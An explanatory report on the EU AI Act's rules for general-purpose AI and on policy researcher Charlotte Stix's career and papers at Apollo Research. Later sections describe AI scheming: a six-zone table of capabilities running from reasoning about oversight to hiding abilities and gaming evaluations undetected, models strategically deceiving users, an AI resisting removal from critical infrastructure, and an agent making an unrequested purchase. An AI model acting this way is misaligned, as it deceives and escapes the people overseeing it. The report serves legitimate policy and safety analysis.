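# Charlotte Stix on the EU AI Act and the rules for general-purpose AI

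## The AI Act and Charlotte Stix's part in European AI policy

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended and adopted it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Charlotte Stix is a policy researcher who worked in the Commission's robotics and AI unit in 2017 and 2018 and later coordinated its expert group on AI. She now heads governance at Apollo Research, a company that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour.

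The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is something a person can use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained component inside it, which needs at least a user interface to become a system. The duties for systems depend mostly on how they are used, while the duties for general-purpose models apply whatever anyone later builds with them.

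### Risk tiers for AI systems

The Act's rules for AI systems are based on risk. More dangerous uses carry heavier duties, and the Act bans the most dangerous outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, the official overview of the law, lists nine banned uses. One is using software to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk systems, the next tier, are legal, but their providers must meet strict requirements before selling them or putting them into service. The provider of a typical high-risk system, such as software that sorts CVs for a recruiter, has to run a risk management system, keep logs, check the quality of the data, make human oversight possible and register the product in an EU database. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, and the difference matters for the timetable below. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas,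 including employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI used as a safety component of a product under those laws also counts as high-risk.

A third tier carries only transparency duties, such as letting people know that they are talking to a chatbot and not a human. All other systems, such as spam filters, have no duties under the risk tiers. According to European Commission guidance, an estimate from the time of the original proposal was that 85% of AI systems fall into this last group.

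### The separate track for general-purpose models

Parliament and Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many different products. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) gives a rule of thumb that the model has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and was trained on a large amount of data. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series are the standard example.

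Article 53 sets the basic duties, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains in question-and-answer form. A provider must:

- document the model's technical details and hand them to the authorities on request;
- give the companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

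Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights (the trained parameters) and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models classified as posing systemic risk.

In the Act, systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Examples in the recitals include models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that escape their developers' control. Nobody can measure such risk directly, so Article 51 uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

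One practical advantage of the threshold is that a company has to reserve computing power long before it trains a large model, so it knows early whether it will cross the threshold. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, and the Act allows for corrections in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its tested capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also move the threshold as the technology changes.

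Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks it may create, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, meaning that they make it available there for the first time. Stix has written about the disputed question of how far the duties apply to models that a company uses only internally.

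Her work repeatedly refers to the Code of Practice and the AI Office. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that shows providers how to meet Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office is the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, can create that presumption. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not yet requested any for these models.

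### The timetable as of December 2026

The Act applies in stages, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, changed several of them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement, including fines for general-purpose model providers |
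| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive areas in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The Commission could not penalise providers of general-purpose models for breaching their duties until 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

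The high-risk rules for Annex III were also due to start that day. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them by sixteen months, and the rules for Annex I products by twelve. Parliament and Council signed the text on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

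The official reason for the delay was that companies had nothing to comply with in practice. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and many national authorities were not ready either. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The others were still in development then.

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves a product's performance or convenience no longer counts as one. It moved machinery from the Act's direct scope to the sector's own law. It also softened the duty to train staff. Companies once had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" and now have to take measures that support it.

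The amendments strengthened central control in one respect. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models, fits that description. The Office also gained sole responsibility for AI in the online platforms and search engines that EU law already designates as very large. National authorities remain responsible for several fields, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. For the systems it oversees, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, order access to the AI system and impose daily penalty payments. The legislators promised the Office adequate resources for this work but did not name a sum.

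The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. As of December 2026, the rules for the most capable models are therefore enforceable, while most of the rules for high-risk systems, the core of the Commission's original proposal, will not apply for at least another year.

### Stix's career

Stix came to AI policy from philosophy. Her CV, published by the European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference, lists a philosophy degree from University College London and a master's in cognitive sciences and philosophy from the London School of Economics. In 2016 and 2017 she worked for the World Future Council in London on emerging technologies and future generations. She advocated rights for future generations there, according to Knowledge4Innovation's *Charlotte Stix*, a speaker biography from her doctoral years. The job suggests that her concern with long-term risk did not begin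 late in her career, though it is little evidence of her views on AI.

Stix worked in the European Commission's robotics and AI unit in Luxembourg from 2017 to 2018. According to her biography at DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, she oversaw €18 million in projects and contributed to the EU's AI strategy. She then moved to the University of Cambridge as a research associate and policy officer at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Her project there, described in CSaP's Cambridge profile *Charlotte Stix*, dealt with how technologists and policymakers can work together, and how industry leaders can weigh near-term business against longer-term challenges. From 2018 she also advised Element AI, a Montreal start-up, on its dealings in Europe. She had therefore worked for both a future regulator and an AI company before the AI Act was proposed.

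She next coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which advised the Commission from 2018 to 2020 and wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines. Her biographies give no dates for the post, but *Charlotte Stix*, her biography for the German computer science conference Informatik 2021, lists it as her most recent position at the time. She was not one of the group's 52 members, so its guidelines are not necessarily her opinion.

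By 2021 she was a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, working on the ethical, policy and regulatory challenges of AI, and also held a fellowship at the Cambridge centre. Much of her academic writing on EU policy dates from these years. She also continued to run the EuropeanAI newsletter from her earlier time at Cambridge, and by then it had more than 1,900 subscribers. Her biographies describe it as "widely seen as the definitive resource" on EU AI policy, but such biographies usually come from their subject, so the subscriber count is better evidence of its reach.

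What she did between Eindhoven and Apollo is unclear. The biographies from her doctoral years and the later profiles from Apollo and the World Economic Forum mention no post in between, and none gives the date she joined Apollo. The Forum's profile, *Charlotte S*, lists her as Dr. Stix, Head of AI Governance. She had the same title on Apollo Research's *Team* page in January 2026, and by November 2026 she had become Chief Governance Officer.

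### Apollo Research

Apollo started in 2023 and specialises in the danger of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its evaluators put a model into a constructed situation and watch whether it deceives the people it works for. Apollo Research (2024), in a review of its first year, describes an early demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in which language models strategically deceived their users under pressure. The company has since broadened its aim. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks testing current models second, behind research into whether and how scheming will arise in future ones.

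Much of this work depends on the companies whose models Apollo examines. According to *Marius Hobbhahn*, the Foresight Institute's profile of Apollo's chief executive, Apollo tests models before release for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, and its results appear in the safety documentation of models from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Its relationship with OpenAI became closer in November 2026. Under the arrangement Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of that work.

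Apollo Research generally charges its clients the market rate. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), no fee may depend on the result, the company takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a client stay out of that client's evaluation. Philanthropic grants have also funded part of the work, including one of $2,178,700 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*.

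In January 2026 Apollo Research changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations as a reason, and predicted that frontier AI safety would be "a large market" that it intended to "build out and shape" (Apollo Research, 2026). It now also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents.

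Apollo's incentives bear on how to read the policy advice that Stix and her colleagues give. Article 55 obliges providers to evaluate their most capable models, and Apollo sells evaluations. A strict reading of that duty would be good for its business, especially if it required outside evaluators. But Apollo also needs those providers' cooperation to get access to their models, which gives it a reason to avoid antagonising them. Its rules on fees and recusal protect individual test results but do not remove either incentive from its policy work.

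Apollo Research's published papers and articles are only part of what its governance team has told European officials. *EU Policy Researcher*, the company's job advertisement for a post under the Head of AI Governance, described projects at both EU and member-state level and said that most of the team's work to date was "non-public and shared directly with key decision-makers".

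## Ethics, competitiveness and a European AI agency, 2018 to 2022

Stix (2021) compiled a survey of the EU's AI strategy, funding and research networks while she was at Cambridge and advising Element AI. Although dated 2021, the survey must have been written around the start of 2019, because it describes the AI HLEG's draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 as still out for consultation and the final version as due in the first quarter of 2019.

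Stix wanted to correct the impression that the EU was "on the waiting bench" in AI. She concluded that it had a good basis for leadership in "ethical AI", with strong data protection law, an expert group working on guidelines and an online forum where any citizen could comment. She thought this could become a competitive advantage if the EU acted quickly. But she also thought ethics had to be part of a wider strategy, which would probably also need cutting-edge research, successful commercial products and national plans that fitted together.

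Funding was a particular weakness. Venture capital investment across all sectors was about €6.5 billion in the EU in 2016 and €39.4 billion in the United States, according to Commission figures that Stix cites. One of the EU's responses was VentureEU, a fund with €410 million of EU money and a target of raising another €2.1 billion. Even if it had met that target, the fund would have equalled less than a tenth of the 2016 gap with the US. The Commission also planned to spend €1.5 billion on AI research and innovation between 2018 and 2020, an increase of 70%.

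Stix also worried that researchers were leaving Europe and that foreign companies were buying promising European firms. SoftBank had bought the chip designer ARM, Midea the robot maker KUKA, and Twitter the start-up Magic Pony. She pointed to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a possible model for larger-scale research.

She did not judge whether all this would be enough for the EU to lead, and the later evidence is discouraging. The European Court of Auditors found that the investment plans of 2018 were neither clearly defined nor well coordinated, and the gap with the US has grown since, according to Euractiv's *The Tech Brief*. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) still called for more investment and warned that the EU's turn to deregulation could damage its credibility in setting norms for others. Deregulation also conflicts with Stix's hope that ethics would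 make Europe more competitive, because it implies that rules are a burden.

### From ethics guidelines to law

The AI HLEG published its final guidelines in April 2019. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and they contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
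- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

An assessment list turns these into questions developers can ask about their own systems. The Commission began testing the list in June 2019, using 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys and an online forum for comments.

In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Stix (2021) tried to explain why most ethics documents of this kind have little effect on governments. In her view, few clear changes in government policy had resulted from any set of AI principles, though she allowed that it might be too early to tell, since most of the documents were less than two years old. She wrote the article while coordinating the expert group and declared that she had used no confidential information from it.

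Her main explanation is that people draft principles without planning how to carry them out. The wording is also often vague. In one comparison of such documents, more than 81% recommended safety and security in some form. But societies differ on how safe is safe enough, so the agreement may disappear once officials have to set a threshold. Drafters can also lack basic information. New York City set up a task force in 2017 to review its use of automated decisions, and critics blamed its weak recommendations partly on a lack of resources to study the field.

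Stix therefore proposed that a drafting group begin with a "landscape assessment", a review of what the technology can do, what the public understands and what existing law covers. The group should consult outsiders during drafting and again after publication, because a single consultation at the start tends to produce broad questions and generic answers. The finished document should come with tools for putting it into practice, such as testing by red teams (people who try to make a system fail), audit trails and safe ways for employees to raise concerns.

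She took much of this from the AI HLEG's working methods. Her best evidence that they worked is that the Commission, in its 2020 plans for legislation, based the duties for high-risk systems on the seven requirements. The final Act partly supports her claim. It made human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency binding duties for those systems, but not societal and environmental well-being, and its recital 27 describes the seven as non-binding principles. Still, one success is weak evidence for a general method, especially when she helped to run the process. The group also had an advantage that most writers of ethics principles lack, because the Commission had appointed it and was going to draft the law.

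Stix also lists critics' complaints about the guidelines. They said that industry had too much influence, that the text obscured the "red lines" AI should not cross, and that no governance structure supported it. Industry had 23 of the group's 52 seats, academia 19 and civil society 10, by the count in Stix's survey. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, called the guidelines ethics washing, the use of ethical language in place of real constraints.

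Stix conceded that the balance between industry and civil society could have been better. She suggested that the Commission select missing groups directly, such as the European Network Against Racism, instead of relying only on open calls. She took no position on the criticism of the guidelines as a whole. The charge that the guidelines were a way to avoid regulation became much weaker in April 2021, when the Commission proposed a binding law. But the proposed law included bans, which suggests that the critics who wanted red lines were at least partly right.

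In *The ghost of AI governance past, present and future*, Stix (2022) placed the link between the guidelines and the law in a longer history. She argued that the EU adopted trustworthy AI early and then used it as the guiding principle for a coherent series of measures, from the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, through the Commission's AI strategy and White Paper, to the proposed AI Act. She presented the European approach as "a third way" in AI, which people usually describe as a contest between the US and China.

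This account fits the rules for high-risk systems better than it fits the Act as a whole. The Act now covers the most capable AI through a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, and neither the 2019 guidelines nor the Commission's 2021 proposal had such a set.

In her 2021 articles, Stix described the Act's risk-based classification but did not argue for or against sorting AI by use. She was more interested in how to keep the high-risk list up to date, one of the tasks she considered for a new European agency.

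### Four roles for a European AI agency

In *Foundations for the Future*, published five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Stix (2021) argued for thinking early about the design of AI institutions, because institutions are difficult to change once they exist. New AI laws would require new institutions, which would then make some later policies easy and others hard. In a crisis, governments tend to use the bodies and legal texts they already have, because that is faster than creating new ones. Experts also disagreed so much about the future of AI that nobody could say what the rules would eventually have to cover.

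The Commission's proposal did not include an EU agency for AI, although Parliament had asked for one in 2017 and 2019. Stix thought one might well appear within ten years, which left time to influence its design. She described four roles it could take, alone or in combination, and declined to say which was best.

As a **coordinator**, the agency would help national authorities and testing bodies work together, much as the European Data Protection Board already does for data protection authorities. Stix warned that such a body, though it looks neutral, would amplify whatever its members already agreed on, and that members with more resources could dominate it. Having 27 member states might also make it slow. She expected it to be most useful with a narrow task, such as helping countries apply the AI Act consistently. The EU has since built much of this. The Act created a European AI Board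 with a representative from every member state, and the AI Office serves as its secretariat.

An **analyser** would collect data and point out problems. It might find, for example, that assessments of one type of high-risk system were slow across the EU, and recommend more bodies to carry them out. Stix was concerned about independence, because an organisation that commissions a study, frames the question and supplies the data may shape the answer without intending to. She also suggested an observatory that would measure and forecast AI progress and track inputs such as computing power. The nearest equivalent in the Act is a scientific panel of independent experts, which can formally alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

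As a developer, the agency would write policy proposals and have enough standing for decision-makers to adopt them. Stix wanted it to be more independent than the Commission, which had both supported the ethics guidelines and drafted the law based on them. She also wanted its mandate to outlast election cycles. She cited commissioners for future generations as a warning, a subject she knew from her time at the World Future Council. Several governments had tried to add these posts to their existing structures, but they mostly failed within a short time.

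In its developer role, the agency would watch the technology, identify new kinds of AI system that ought to count as high-risk, and propose adding them to the high-risk list. It would work with the Commission, the European AI Board and other expert groups on these additions.

No independent agency has this job today. Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission can add uses to the list in Annex III, but only within the eight areas already there, and only if the new use is at least as risky as the existing ones. The Act also has provisions for regulatory learning, which let regulators adjust the rules as they gain experience, but Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues point out in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) that these operate within a complex network. Stix's proposal would have made one organisation clearly responsible for finding gaps. But even a frequently updated list of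 uses is a poor fit for general-purpose models, because they have no single use.

An **investigator** would check whether companies or public bodies follow the rules. Its value depends on its legal powers, since a body that can only request documents relies on the goodwill of those it investigates. Stix gave the example of an agency auditing the private bodies that certify AI products, so that standards are equally high in every member state. She left open whether the investigator should also be able to punish offenders.

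The AI Office is strongest as an investigator. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. For the AI systems it supervises, it also has the inspection powers added in July 2026. The Office is part of the Commission, which therefore both investigates providers and imposes any fines.

### Independence, staff and equipment

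As a Commission unit, the AI Office is much less independent than the agency Stix described. Legally, the power to supervise general-purpose models belongs to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the Office. The Commission also promotes European AI investment and proposes changes to the Act. Officials who find a serious problem with a popular model therefore work for an institution with reasons to want that model available in Europe. But a separate agency would have needed its own founding law, and the Commission could set up an internal office much faster.

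Stix ended her article with the equipment and people that such an institution needs, arguing that it should have its own access to computing power, data and testing facilities. Without these, it has to rely on others, by which she seems to mean technology companies, to tell it what the technology can do, and they can use that reliance to shape the rules. She wanted public bodies to be able to check what they are told, not to become technology companies themselves.

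Outside experts can fill some gaps, but the staff must know enough to ask them the right questions. Stix recommended hiring people with technical, legal and social science backgrounds. She also warned that member states might expect posts for their own nationals, which could make it harder to hire for expertise.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. That is probably enough to examine a company's own test results and repeat some of them, but it seems too few to study every major model in depth, particularly as new versions come out every few months. The Act allows the Commission to bring in outside experts for evaluations but requires them to be independent of AI providers. This requirement protects against the dependence that Stix warned about, but it could also rule out experienced evaluators such as Apollo, whose clients include those providers.

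### Early concern about advanced AI

Stix's EU papers from these years are mostly about ethics, funding and administration, but they occasionally refer to much more powerful AI. In the survey she mentions that a European advisory committee discussed the dangers of superintelligence, and suggests that the EU could lead in measuring and forecasting AI. In *Foundations for the Future* she wants institutions that can cope with decades of growing AI capabilities.

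Stix wrote *Bridging the Gap* (2021) with Matthijs Maas, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, while she was coordinating the Commission's expert group. They were concerned about a split among AI policy researchers. Some worked on present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, while others worried about future systems, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities across most tasks. Stix and Maas cite the view that handling such systems carelessly could create catastrophic risks, even to the long-term survival of societies.

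They proposed that the two groups cooperate on policy without first settling their differences. In constitutional law, an "incompletely theorized agreement" is an agreement on what to do but not on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. Such agreements are useful when a decision is urgent and the underlying dispute shows no sign of ending.

Stix and Maas suggested AI-generated disinformation as one area for cooperation. People worried about the next election and people worried about how society will handle far more powerful AI can both support rules against it. They also suggested military AI, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and protection against hidden manipulation of people's behaviour.

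They also argued that the split could weaken both groups' influence, because policymakers might come to treat them as rival interest groups. They cited three historical cases. In 1975, researchers agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA at a conference in Asilomar. Experts who united against missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to get politicians more involved. The examples make the argument plausible, but three selected cases cannot show that unity made the difference.

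Stix and Maas acknowledged several weaknesses in their proposal. Such an agreement may collapse when AI changes and the hidden disagreement starts to matter. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both groups to a better policy. A careless agreement may settle on vague principles with no policy attached, a failure Stix also describes in *Actionable Principles*.

The article explains how someone could both work on ethics guidelines and care about catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence of how likely Stix thought a catastrophe was, because she wrote it with a specialist in existential risk and they deliberately took no position on how plausible AGI was. But they wanted policies that would remain useful if AI became much more capable.

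By 2022 general-purpose AI was part of the negotiations on the Act. Stix's EuropeanAI Newsletter (2022) briefly notes that Parliament was discussing how such systems should relate to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing new AI. It mentions concerns about legal certainty and innovation. Most of the issue is about foreign subsidies and chip factories, and it doesn't discuss catastrophic risk.

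## General-purpose models, systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified an AI system by its intended purpose. This works for software that sorts CVs, because the provider knows what customers will do with it, but it works badly for a large language model, which one customer may use to summarise news and another to screen job applicants. If the rules depend only on use, the model's developer may have no duties. The small company that builds the hiring tool is then responsible for a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

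The Council was the first to try to fix this, with amendments that added a section on general-purpose AI, according to *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Parliament went further after generative AI became popular. Its June 2023 draft introduced duties for "foundation models", according to the law firm CMS, and by the end of the year negotiators were considering extra tiers for "very capable" models and for general-purpose systems "used at scale". In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google urged them to drop the "at scale" tier, and the final law does not have one.

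In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy tried to exempt foundation models from the strict rules, which stalled the negotiations, according to Table.Media's *We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models* (2023). The compromise of 8 December kept basic duties for all general-purpose models and added more for those with systemic risk.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of that deal, examines whether it departs from the original risk-based approach. The Act still sorts AI by risk, but it mostly infers the risk of these models from their capabilities. Capability is an imperfect measure of risk, since a weaker model with hundreds of millions of users may do more harm than a very capable one with good safeguards.

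### Stix's public record on the rules

Stix's own view of this change is hard to find. The EuropeanAI Newsletter's mention of general-purpose AI in 2022 was neutral. No op-ed, interview or talk by her on these rules has turned up, nor any submission by Apollo on the Act or the Code. The newsletter's archive may contain relevant material.

Her team intended to influence the rules. Apollo Research advertised for an EU policy researcher, probably in late 2024, since the advertisement mentions preparations for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Apollo told applicants that they could help shape the drafting of the Code, several key articles of the Act and the classification of risks from general-purpose models. The researcher would write memos, submissions and legal interpretations, and meet officials. The advertisement doesn't show what the team told officials or whether that changed the text.

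The best public evidence is two papers that Stix wrote with colleagues at Apollo, one before the Code was finished and one after.

### Warning signs before release

Pistillo and Stix (2024) argued in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that governments learn about dangerous capabilities too late. Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, and sometimes later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card, the document with the safety results, until August. Pistillo, a former commercial disputes lawyer, works on AI governance at Apollo (Federation of American Scientists, *Matteo Pistillo*).

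They proposed that developers report "precursory capabilities" as soon as internal tests find them. A precursory capability is a skill that a more dangerous one requires. To empty a bank vault, for example, a thief has to understand locks, and before that has to be able to hold the tools. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers break a possible accident down into the events that lead to it.

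Pistillo and Stix arranged these skills in zones that end at a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming:

| Zone | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about itself, about oversight that might apply to it, and about how it and others can affect each other |
| 2 | Achieve goals, understand exactly how others oversee it, and reason about having different goals and pursuing them covertly |
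| 3 | Work out that discovery would make its goals harder to achieve, and that it needs to evade or weaken oversight |
| 4 | Pursue goals covertly, hide its abilities, or pretend in tests to share its developers' goals |
| 5 | Do the same under strong oversight |
| 6 | Game evaluations without anyone noticing |

Suppose a developer's tests show a model reaching zone 2 several months before release. The developer would tell its national AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. The institute would protect the report and alert its counterparts abroad, provided they could keep the information secure. If the model later began hiding its abilities, the institute would tighten security and might classify the report. The early zones are especially important for scheming, because a model in zone 6 would by definition pass the tests meant to catch it.

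Pistillo and Stix chose safety institutes partly because most cannot punish anyone, so companies can be more candid with them. The EU's AI Office is an exception, since it also enforces the Act. For the Office, Pistillo and Stix suggested either an internal firewall, modelled on the confidentiality rules of the EU's securities regulator, or leniency like that in cartel cases, where the first company to provide enough evidence escapes a fine. Other researchers had warned that sharing such results early could speed up a race between developers. Pistillo and Stix replied that a neutral body that keeps the results confidential would greatly reduce that danger.

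Their paper and the Act use the term "high-impact capabilities" differently. In the Act, it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Pistillo and Stix use it for roughly any dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. They considered the Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission too late.

This criticism is only partly fair, because the two weeks can start before training ends. Their complaint that the reporting duties are too vague is stronger. A notice that a model belongs to the top class does not show the Commission how close the model is to scheming or to any other specific danger.

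The proposal would also need researchers to agree on which skills lead to which dangers, and Pistillo and Stix present their table only as an illustration. An early warning is also useful only if models have not already passed it. In 2023, Apollo showed language models strategically deceiving their users, which suggests that some models had reached part of zone 4 before the paper came out.

### The Loss of Control Playbook

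A year later Stix was the lead author of a longer report on what might happen if such warnings fail. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sort failures by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation is a small harm that people can easily contain. OpenAI's Operator agent, for instance, bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
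- Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four ended in extinction. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. Their graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, but they used the same cost estimate for both, so the graph in effect ranks the scenarios by cost. They acknowledge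 that cost may not be a perfect measure.

Stix and colleagues use these degrees to interpret the Code, which defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Read literally, this definition would cover Operator's unwanted purchase. They argue that the drafters probably meant something more serious. All the concrete scenarios they found were above the $1.4 billion line, and the Code describes systemic risks as having a significant impact on the EU market.

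The argument from the Code's own wording is convincing. The argument from the literature is weaker, because people who write disaster scenarios naturally choose large disasters. Stix and colleagues also admit that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse failures. If the narrow reading means companies need not treat these deviations as a loss-of-control risk, regulators could miss the kind of early warning that Pistillo and Stix had wanted.

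The *Playbook*'s practical advice is mostly about how people use AI. Stix and colleagues explain that researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what those capabilities consist of or at what level they become dangerous. This is awkward for the 2024 proposal, which depends on such agreement. The *Playbook* therefore recommends controlling three things that do not require agreement on capabilities.

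The first is the deployment context, meaning the task and the setting. A military system that transcribes old documents is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets. They class critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

The other two are affordances (the tools and resources a system can access) and permissions (what it may do with them). An assistant that answers customers' emails needs a mailbox but doesn't need to create cloud computing accounts. It could have permission to draft replies but not to send them. The general rule is to give a system only the access it needs for its task, which is already standard practice in computer security.

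This is sensible advice, but Stix and colleagues don't expect it to be enough in the long run. Restrictions make AI less useful, so companies and governments will be tempted to loosen them, and more advanced systems may persuade people to do so. Stix and colleagues predict a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment, where the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. They think it very likely that society will eventually face a loss-of-control threat, but their argument is theoretical and they give no probability. They recommend testing, monitoring and emergency plans to keep the vulnerability from ever turning into a disaster.

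The advice pays attention to how AI is used, and in this respect it is closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal than to the rules for general-purpose models. But the Act covers the three high-stakes settings unevenly. Critical infrastructure is on its high-risk list, AI research is not, and systems used exclusively for military purposes are exempt.

### What the final Code requires

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company must develop scenarios of how it could occur, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable.

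Each company must also write a safety framework that sets out tiers of risk and the protections each tier requires. In it, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life and a full assessment before placing it on the market. They report the results to the AI Office.

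Parts of this resemble what Pistillo and Stix proposed, especially the testing during development and the forecasts. The similarities are poor evidence that their proposal influenced the Code, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted policies with capability thresholds. The Code also lets each company define its own tiers, whereas Pistillo and Stix wanted one scale for all developers. It offers only modest protection for candour. Information sent to the Office falls under the Act's confidentiality rules, and reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

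The *Playbook* has less in common with the Code, which covers models but not the systems built from them. Under the Code, companies must consider the software and computing power that a model will foreseeably have. But the Code does not govern how much access a bank or hospital gives an AI agent, which is central to the *Playbook*'s advice.

The Code does not name scheming as one of its four risks, but its material on loss of control includes the related behaviours of deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. The Code also requires test methods that minimise the chance of a model deceiving its evaluators, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). That rule matters for all four risks, because a reassuring result on a bioweapons test, for example, means little if the model can hide its abilities.

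Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A company is exempt if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a large loophole, since few organisations have the necessary expertise. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions.

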